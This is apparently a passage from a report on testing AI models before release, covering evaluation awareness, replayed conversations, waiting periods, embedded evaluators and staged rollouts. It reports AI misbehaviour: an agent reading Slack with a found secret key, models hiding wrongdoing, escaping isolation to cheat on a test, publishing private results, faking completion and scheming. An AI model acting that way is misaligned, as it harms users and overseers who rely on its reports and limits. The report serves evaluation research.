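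Anthropic uses a narrower measure, the share of audit transcripts in which the model's internal states suggest that awareness of a test shaped a choice. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Because the 96% and 43% figures come from different tests, comparing them doesn't show which organisation's tests are more realistic.

It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives almost no indication of the effect's size, or even its direction. Anthropic reported only modest effects for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5.

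A model can behave worse when it knows it is being tested, although people usually assume it behaves better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about grading obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that what a model thinks the test is about may help explain this. For example, a model might treat a locked door in an artificial setting as part of the puzzle. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested simply by assuming that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

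### Simulating agents and their tools

A model can write a chat reply from the text of the conversation alone, but an agent also reads files, runs programs and contacts other systems, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Its next step depends on the results. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used the coding agent Codex. The simulator had the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool requests and responses, and read-only access to network services. It could return the earlier response if the new agent repeated a request, and if the agent tried something new, it could run it in the copied code or make up a plausible response.

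To measure realism, the team showed a judge model two endings to a session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a simulator set up for a new kind of task may do worse at first.

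In September 2026 OpenAI applied the method to Astra. It reran 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a monitor to look for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If we treat these counts as independent, the difference of 39 has a standard error of about 10, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

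In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, without asking for permission. Across all tasks, Astra received fewer flags in total than GPT-5.6 Sol but more for searching for credentials.

There are two reasons to be careful with the halving. First, Astra seems to have noticed the simulation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, but this doesn't account for cases where a model noticed the test without mentioning it. Second, the simulation was less realistic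 than in the earlier study, though still fairly realistic. The judge picked Astra's simulated ending as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% in that study.

The monitor also judged misconduct from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. This could explain some of the drop in flags, but probably not all of it, because Astra also did much better in workplace tests that counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. Without an instruction on when to ask for confirmation, Astra caused such outcomes in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

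### A version for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can't normally see a developer's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. The WildChat collection holds a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published.

Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, but not to make a close choice between two versions.

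*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with five OpenAI models. When given conversations from WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model. But forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

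Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

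A small organisation could afford such a simulation. Grading 100,000 replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour takes 1.9 million gradings, which would cost about $9,500 at an assumed half a cent each. Generating the replies in three days would mean producing about 23 a minute around the clock, so a strict limit on requests could be a bigger obstacle than money.

Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. The resulting ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes situations with simulated users, for the 11 models included in both.

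One explanation is that ordinary chats reveal a general quality of a model that also predicts how it behaves when the stakes are high. Another is that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as poor judgement about what to refuse. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. The ranking hardly changed when o3 was the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

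### What a replay cannot recover

Replay can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. If people sent 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day. For rarer and more serious failures, evaluators still need the targeted attacks and statistical methods described earlier.

Replay also leaves out users' reactions to the new model, as do the tests on real chat histories by Moore and colleagues. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. This method can't be used on a replay of one reply, because no user has responded to that reply.

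Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns. That may hold for behaviours a grader can recognise in one reply, but detecting slower harms still requires the tests of prolonged use described earlier.

The method also misses new uses. People will ask a more capable model for things they never asked of its predecessor, and a new tool or connection to other software leads to requests that no old conversation contains. The GPT-5 series was a fairly easy test of the method in this respect, because the models were similar and followed each other within months. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the results would hold after a sudden jump in capability. They also suggest using the most recent conversations available, partly because rates of misbehaviour can change even while a single model is in use.

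The sample also omits some existing uses. For its ChatGPT forecasts, the team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, employees' conversations, any conversation with an attached file, and all use through the API, the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models. The sample therefore contains no conversations about a crisis held in a Temporary Chat, and none that include an uploaded medical scan. An evaluator should find out what share of total use the sample covers and test the missing parts separately.

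So far the evidence that these forecasts work comes from OpenAI, and no other developer appears to have published a similar check against its own traffic. Sheahan and Carroll could rank other companies' models, but without those companies' private conversations they couldn't check whether the rates they measured matched real use. Williams and colleagues have encouraged other developers to test how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their own models. WildChat consists entirely of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may predict the behaviour of newer OpenAI models better than it predicts the behaviour of other companies' models.

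## Choosing how long to wait before release

Several of the tests described so far take more time than outside evaluators usually get. A developer can give them that time by holding a new model back for a set period. Anthropic adopted a short waiting period for its strongest models in November 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait much longer.

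### Length, scope and starting point

Setting a waiting period means deciding how long it lasts, what the developer may not do during it, and which model checkpoint it starts from. News reports mostly give the length. The other two choices matter as much, because the restrictions determine whom the wait protects and the checkpoint determines whether evaluators test the model people will use.

A developer can delay public release, internal deployment or the use of the new model in training its successors. Delaying public release protects users and anyone they might attack with the model's help. It doesn't protect the developer's own systems, or outsiders those systems can reach, because staff can keep using the model. Delaying internal deployment also protects those systems and outsiders, but the developer can't learn from its staff's experience with the model during the delay.

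Anthropic's new rule applies to models that advance the frontier. For the first 14 days after training one, the company will not use it in research to develop later models, CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A company that followed only this rule could still release a model to the public on day three.

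The waiting period can start at an early checkpoint or at the version the developer means to ship. Starting early gives evaluators more days, but the model may change before release, as GPT-5.5's safeguards did after UK AISI broke them. Starting late means the results apply to the released model, but if every late fix restarts the wait, a developer who finds a flaw on day 25 of a 28-day wait has a reason not to fix it.

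One way around this is to start the waiting period when training ends and add a shorter wait after each later change, long enough to repeat the tests that change could affect. UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 took only hours of work, so a few days might be enough to recheck a new filter. Further training of the model itself would need a longer wait.

A developer can also end the wait when the model passes a test instead of on a fixed date. OpenAI, for example, set a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra. If passing is the only requirement, the developer can release the model before evaluators have had time to look for anything unexpected. A fixed date has a different weakness, because on its own it allows release regardless of what evaluators found.

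Anthropic combined a minimum wait with a progress condition when it postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

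### What extra days buy

Extra time is especially valuable when a model's scores are still rising as evaluators improve their methods. METR had six days to test OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Small changes to the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, had raised the model's performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A low score at that point might have been due as much to METR's unfinished setup as to the model's limits. With another week or two, METR could have kept adjusting the scaffold to see whether the gains stopped.

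Apollo needed time with Claude Opus 4.6 for a different reason, which was to design better tests. In preliminary tests, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Running the same tests for three more weeks would have left the same doubt, and it is hard to predict how long designing better ones takes.

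A longer wait does not make every test affordable. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for a set of 20.

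Developers can also use the wait to fix their own systems. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says delaying pretraining let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests that waiting can be worthwhile even if evaluators learn nothing new about the model.

A developer can base the wait on the slowest test that could change its decision. By the earlier estimates, replaying 100,000 public conversations takes about three days if rate limits allow, and simulating three months of use by one character takes about two days. Both can run during a four-week panel of volunteers, so the panel alone determines the wait. Assuming it takes another week to analyse the panel's answers, the wait is 35 days.

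Without the panel, a week or two might be enough for everything else. If the developer would release the model whatever the panel showed, it should skip the panel and follow users after release instead.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried a very short wait in February 2026, when it held a 24-hour internal alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before allowing widespread internal use. According to the model's system card, this was the first time Anthropic had arranged such a review. Early signs during training had suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities, and Anthropic wanted assurance that it would not cause damage when working with the company's internal infrastructure. The model passed, and Anthropic made an early version available to staff on 24 February.

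Anthropic published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April. By then the company's tests had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic decided against general release and gave the model to a few partners for defensive security work.

Internal use had also exposed problems in Anthropic's own safety processes. Anthropic describes a few actions by early internal versions of the model as rare, highly capable and reckless. The card also analyses cases in which the model hid wrongdoing, such as covering up a way round its permissions.

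Even so, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure. A model that rarely fails can still cause serious incidents if a company uses it heavily. Suppose the 24-hour review had consisted of 5,000 independent runs, all clean (Anthropic's real number may be very different). By the rule of three, the failure rate could still have been as high as 0.06%. If staff then gave the model 100,000 tasks over six weeks, about 60 could have gone wrong.

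A day is long enough to catch a model that misbehaves often, and the review was a small burden on Anthropic. Internal use served as the longer test for rarer failures, but it exposed the company's real systems to the model. A developer can reduce that danger by starting with few staff, narrow permissions and close monitoring. With Astra, OpenAI monitored complete records of the model's work, including its written reasoning.

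### Where the proposed periods come from

Companies, officials and Amodei have chosen periods ranging from one day to 90 days. The next table shows what share of slow failures would begin within each period, using the two assumptions from the earlier section on clean tests. Under both assumptions, half of the failures begin within 60 days, but under the second, none begins before day 30. The figures apply only if people or agents use the model throughout the wait, because failures don't show up in a model nobody is using.

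| Period | Length in calendar days | What it blocks | Share shown, constant hazard | Share shown, minimum onset of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview | 1 | Widespread internal use | 1% | 0% |
| Anthropic's rule of November 2026 | 14 | Research to develop later models | 15% | 0% |
| EU code of practice, 20 business days | 28 | No particular use; it sets time for evaluation | 28% | 0% |
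| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 | Use of the model to improve later ones | 50% to 65% | 50% to 75% |

The EU figure of four weeks, which the AEF-1 standard shares, is a reasonable allowance for the work that evaluators have to do. They may have to design new tests, find out why some fail, adapt them to the model and run them again.

Few outside evaluators have had four weeks, so there is little evidence on whether that is enough. None of the windows in the opening section's table reaches 20 business days. External testers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024, according to the technical report quoted by miclchen, but Google gave no exact figure.

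Amodei's range has a different purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei argues that AI can't yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding but may soon be able to, and that a wait would keep the process from accelerating out of control. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which is some evidence that the process has begun.

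Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, which gives a rough idea of how a wait would affect the pace of development. If successive models also finish training about 73 days apart, a 14-day wait would leave each model about 59 days in which it could help build its successor. A 60-day wait would leave about 13 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none, so the model could contribute only to later generations.

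A wait of 60 to 90 days could therefore plausibly break the link between one generation and the next, while a 14-day wait would be much less effective. The developer would lose less than 60 to 90 days of progress, because the previous model could keep helping with research during the wait. The interval between models might also grow, and the wait would then take up a smaller share of it.

Anna Wang's proposal, also from November 2026, starts with a 10-day wait and raises it to 90 days. Under the table's assumptions, that would raise the share of slow failures that appear before release from 11% to 65% with a constant hazard, and from zero to 75% with a minimum onset of 30 days. Starting with a short wait is practical because evaluators may not yet have enough good tests to fill 90 days, and the first wait would show what they can do with the time.

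Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has kept to a voluntary wait. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Safety work may be hard to separate from other research, since a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, might make it both safer and more capable.

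### Testing before the final checkpoint

Harm can occur before any wait for public release would end, as the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face shows. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The main cause was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

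Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that the models were trying to cheat on their test and that Hugging Face held the answers. The day before OpenAI announced the break-in, it disclosed a separate case in which it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. That model had published its benchmark results online despite an instruction to keep them private.

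Waiting another 90 days before public release would not have prevented either case, because the public never had access to the models involved. Blocking internal deployment might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, since it happened during the kind of testing that a waiting period is meant to allow. Longer testing also gives a dangerous model more opportunities to do damage, so evaluators need secure test environments before they extend their tests.

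Better isolation may not be enough for much stronger models. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure container for something much smarter than its builders.

Apollo's objection to relying on final checkpoints covers scheming as well as accidents during testing. A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published shortly before the Hugging Face incident, argues that tests of the final model will miss a schemer only if two things are true. The model must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing visibly wrong while its developers can catch it. Its reasoning must also be too obscure for evaluators to work out what it would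 do in other situations.

A model might develop both qualities in the second half of training. For example, it might openly write about deceiving its graders at one checkpoint, then stop writing about it after further training without giving up the goal. An evaluator who saw only the last checkpoint would find nothing, even with 90 days to look.

Apollo proposes that outside evaluators examine the training itself, in three ways:

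- They could test intermediate checkpoints, either directly or by sending tests for the developer to run.
- They could inspect training data, to see whether the developer rewarded deception by accident.
- They could review the developer's decisions during training, such as what it did after noticing bad behaviour.

The last of these addresses a problem that no test of the final model can settle. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, the training may remove the warning sign but leave its cause in place.

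Most of this work can run in parallel with training, so Apollo Research does not expect it to delay releases, a strong practical advantage over a longer wait at the end. It is less certain that final tests will miss schemers. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and writes that nobody has yet seen schemers emerge in the wild, which makes it hard to know how to test for them. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard.

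Testing during training can't replace a final check, since safeguards and behaviour may change late. But the two objections together are a good reason to start some of the work before the final version's testing period begins. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a similar case more than a year before the incident. It called for earlier tests of dangerous abilities and better forecasts before training begins, and warned that even storing a powerful model is risky because someone might steal it. METR still agreed that testing before deployment can prevent many harms.

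### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders need long-term access to examine training or check that a company is keeping to a wait. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that each frontier company accept embedded evaluators, a team from an outside organisation with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An evaluator with that access could look up the date training ended and see which projects used the new model during the next 14 days.

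OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, compared with the three days Apollo had with Astra. They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

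Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are clearly better than METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have let OpenAI block some conclusions. Apollo still can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

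thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, extends the criticism to the industry and attributes the shortfall partly to companies' wish to protect their intellectual property.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also agreed to an assessment by METR, which is more independent because it takes no payment.

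### The case against delaying public release

Delaying only the public release of a model may make some risks worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in AI Futures Notes by the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, makes this argument about the risk that a misaligned AI takes over and the risk that a few people use AI to gain extreme power.

A company might use a new model internally to build a stronger one. If the new model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it can pass this on to its successor. The successor might cause a catastrophe only after its public release, but by then it may be too late to stop it. It could fake good behaviour to pass its safety tests, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to delay it, and competitors would put pressure on the company to release it. The company should therefore apply safety measures before it hands its AI research to the new model.

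Delaying public release also leaves everyone outside the company with weaker models than people inside it have. The public and governments have less time to understand what is coming, outside researchers have worse models to study and work with, and defenders can't use the best tools. AI Futures Notes tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows training and internal deployment.

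How much a delay matters depends on how quickly new models arrive. If a company produces one every 73 days, the EU's delay of 20 business days (28 calendar days) keeps the public about 0.4 generations behind the company's staff. A four-month delay, about as long as Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public when the post appeared, keeps them 1.6 generations behind. So the argument is much stronger against long delays than against the EU's.

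Misuse is the most immediate reason to delay release. AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably lowers short-term risk. It expects this benefit to fade, since public use helps people understand the risks and gives more defenders access. It judged the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models to be quite low and favored releasing Mythos soon after training.

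That judgement is open to doubt, given what Anthropic's tests had shown about the model's ability to attack major software. Giving the model only to defenders for a few weeks can let them repair flaws before attackers find them. This works best if the developer chooses partners who maintain widely used software and sets a date for reviewing the restriction.

Public release can also help competitors build stronger models, whether they use the released model for research or train on its answers. AI Futures Notes considers this plausibly the biggest downside of releasing early, though not big enough to outweigh the benefits.

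The argument also applies only to the largest risks. If a model encourages delusions or dependence, public release exposes more people to the harm, while internal use barely affects the public. An evaluator who finds such a fault has good reason to delay release until the developer fixes it, even if the developer keeps using the model internally.

Amodei's proposed wait largely avoids the objection, because it restricts the use of a model in AI research rather than its release. AI Futures Notes goes further, recommending that companies publicly release models that can fully or nearly automate AI research before using them for that research. Anthropic's actions are less consistent with this approach. Besides adopting the 14-day rule, it recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to CNA. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, which at least limits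 the gap.

### What drug approval can teach

Drug regulators must decide how many people should take a medicine, and for how long, before they approve it. Their 1994 guideline, ICH E1, covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening. It suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken the drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year.

The numbers fall as the periods get longer because regulators expect most side effects to appear in the first few months. The six-month group shows whether common problems become more or less frequent over time, and can reveal delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. If none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious reaction, the guideline concludes that the one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%, which is the rule of three with n equal to 100.

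AI developers could copy this structure. They already test far more conversations than a drug trial has patients, but few people use a model for long before its release. The trial by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants, more than the guideline's total for a drug, but lasted only four weeks. A developer could recruit a similar number of volunteers and keep a few hundred of them for six months and the rest for one. Most of the results would arrive after the model's release, but they could still lead to changes in that model or the next.

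Even with these trials, many problems appear only after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one later safety event, meaning a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind) or a safety communication from the agency. Only three were withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, so a few more months of testing would probably have caught only a minority of these problems.

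Downing and colleagues also found more safety events among drugs approved close to the agency's deadline, but fewer among those reviewed in less than 200 days. Simple, safe drugs may get through review faster, so the second finding doesn't show that short reviews are better. Together, the findings suggest looking at the pressure on reviewers as well as the length of the review. An AI evaluator with 28 days before a fixed launch date may face the same pressure near the end.

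The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, so a problem that takes 4.2 years to recognise might never be traced to one version. Unlike a drug, a model may recognise that it is being tested, and it may break into another company's computers before its release. Regulators can refuse to approve a drug, but an AI model doesn't need approval from any US agency before its release.

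Developers can also reverse a release much faster than a drug company can recall a medicine. OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, although the rollback couldn't undo the harm the model had already done. A developer can therefore accept more uncertainty about faults that a rollback would stop in time, such as irritating flattery. It should wait longer if the harm would outlast the rollback, as when a model helps someone make a weapon or gives attackers a new way into widely used software.

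## Widening access in stages

Delaying release gives testers more time with a model, but few people use it in the meantime. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the model to a small group, reviews what happened, and then decides whether to admit a larger group. OpenAI used an early version of this approach in 2019, releasing its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, from the smallest size to the largest, and looking for misuse between releases.

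Real users also make requests that testers never thought of, and their conversations don't look like tests. Joey KL, in a short LessWrong post, argues that developers should therefore count gradual deployment as a separate layer of safety evidence, now that models so often recognise evaluations. A model that deliberately waited for wide release before misbehaving would also go undetected during gradual deployment, but most failures aren't deliberate.

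### How much a stage can show

Suppose a model fails badly once in a million conversations, users report one failure in ten, and each user has five conversations a day. In a week, 10,000 users have 350,000 conversations. The expected number of failures is 0.35, so there is a 30% chance of at least one failure and a 3% chance of at least one report. A million users have 35 million conversations in the same week, with about 35 expected failures and a 97% chance of at least one report.

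| Users in the stage | Expected failures in a week | Chance that it happens | Chance of a report | Days needed for a 95% chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 30% | 3% | 600 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 97% | 30% | 60 |
| 1 million | 35 | almost 100% | 97% | 6 |

With 100,000 users, the failure almost certainly happens, but the developer probably doesn't hear about it. Better detection can make up for having fewer users in a stage. If the developer learned of half the failures instead of a tenth, the chance of noticing at least one in that week would rise from 30% to 83%.

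The same arithmetic helps decide how much larger the next stage should be. If a stage of n conversations ends with no reports, and people report a share r of failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than 3/(rn). A next stage with k times as many conversations could then bring up to 3k/r failures. If one failure in ten is reported, that is 300 failures for a tenfold increase and 3,000 for a hundredfold increase. If even a handful of failures would be intolerable, the lack of reports from an early stage isn't enough to justify widening access, and the developer needs other evidence or a safeguard that blocks the failure.

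### Harm before a stop

The harm a faulty release causes before the developer stops it equals the failure rate times daily use times the number of days it takes to detect the problem, decide what to do and roll the model back.

In the example, users report one failure in ten, so about ten failures occur on average before the first report, whatever the size of the stage. The size of the stage determines how many more occur after that. The next table assumes one day to decide and one day to roll back, about as long as the GPT-4o rollback took.

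| Users | Failures a day | Average wait for the first report | Failures while deciding and rolling back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 200 days | 0.1 | about 10 |
| 1 million | 5 | 2 days | 10 | 20 |
| 100 million | 500 | 29 minutes | 1,000 | 1,010 |

With 100 million users, almost all the harm comes after the first report. Deciding on and completing the rollback in four hours instead of two days would reduce the total from 1,010 cases to about 93, while instant detection would prevent only ten. So before the largest stage begins, a developer should rehearse the rollback and agree on who can order it.

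### Setting the stages and the rules

A plan for a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and a developer should set its own based on the harms that worry it most.

| Who gets access | How long | What to measure | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred staff, with narrow permissions | 2 weeks | Complete records of the model's work | Any serious action outside its permissions |
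| Vetted organisations that maintain important software | Until they have repaired an agreed share of the serious flaws found | Repairs, and attempts to get round safeguards | A bypass that opens up many harmful tasks |
| 100,000 randomly chosen users | 30 days | Reports, surveys and wrongly blocked requests | A confirmed severe failure, or a failure rate well above the forecast |
| 1 million randomly chosen users | At least 6 days | The same, plus rarer failures | The same |
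| Everyone | Until withdrawal | The same | The same, with rollback ready |

The plan uses both vetted and randomly selected users. Vetted users are the safer choice when a model could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but they don't represent the public. Random selection gives better information about the public, and volunteers are a poor substitute because they probably use a new model more heavily and for different tasks.

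A million users would probably reveal the failure in the example within six days. But slow harms don't appear any sooner with more users, so each stage also needs a minimum length.

The rules should also distinguish a pause from a rollback. Many reports turn out to be mistaken, and a developer that withdrew a model at every report would never finish a rollout. One credible report of a severe failure could be enough to stop widening access for the time being. If the failure is confirmed, that could be enough to withdraw the model or switch off the feature involved.

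One named person should make that decision, preferably someone who isn't judged on meeting the launch date. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's published risk assessment, according to the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The developer should write down the rules before the first stage, before anyone knows which answer would be convenient.

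### From Project Glasswing to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models in 2026 shows how much of this a developer does in practice. On 7 April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of the public. Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists over 40 further organisations and up to $100 million in usage credits.

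Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported that after about six weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Experts checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

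Repairs went much more slowly. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, the maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Many of the flaws were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before publication, which partly explains the low share. But even a flaw reported on the project's first day would not have reached that limit until 6 July, four weeks after the public release.

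On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations, many of them in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough.

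*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. It also notes that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it launched with safeguards that were strong but imprecise, so the two announcements may conflict less than they seem to. But Anthropic had published no test that the safeguards had to pass before release, so outsiders can't tell what changed in that week.

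Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard uses a probe that reads the model's internal activations in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If it is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most services. In a test of writing exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Anthropic reported at launch that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing window.

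The Glasswing stage gave limited evidence about this release. The partners had used Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 was built on a new model, Mythos 5, which was slightly more capable and scored slightly worse on alignment. The partners had also worked without Fable's new safeguards, which only Anthropic, outside testers (including the US government and UK AISI) and some early customers had tried. Anthropic and its partners seem to have learned much more about flaws in software than about flaws in the model, and neither progress update on the project mentions partners noticing any misbehaviour by the model.

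Anthropic then opened Fable 5 to everyone at once. If 20,000 people at the partners used Mythos Preview and 200 million people could use Fable 5 (both figures are guesses), access grew 10,000-fold. By the formula above, even if both stages had used the same model and lasted equally long, a first stage with no failures would not rule out 300,000 failures in the second.

### The first weeks after public release

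| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to Glasswing partners |
| 11 June | Anthropic replaced a hidden safeguard with a visible one |
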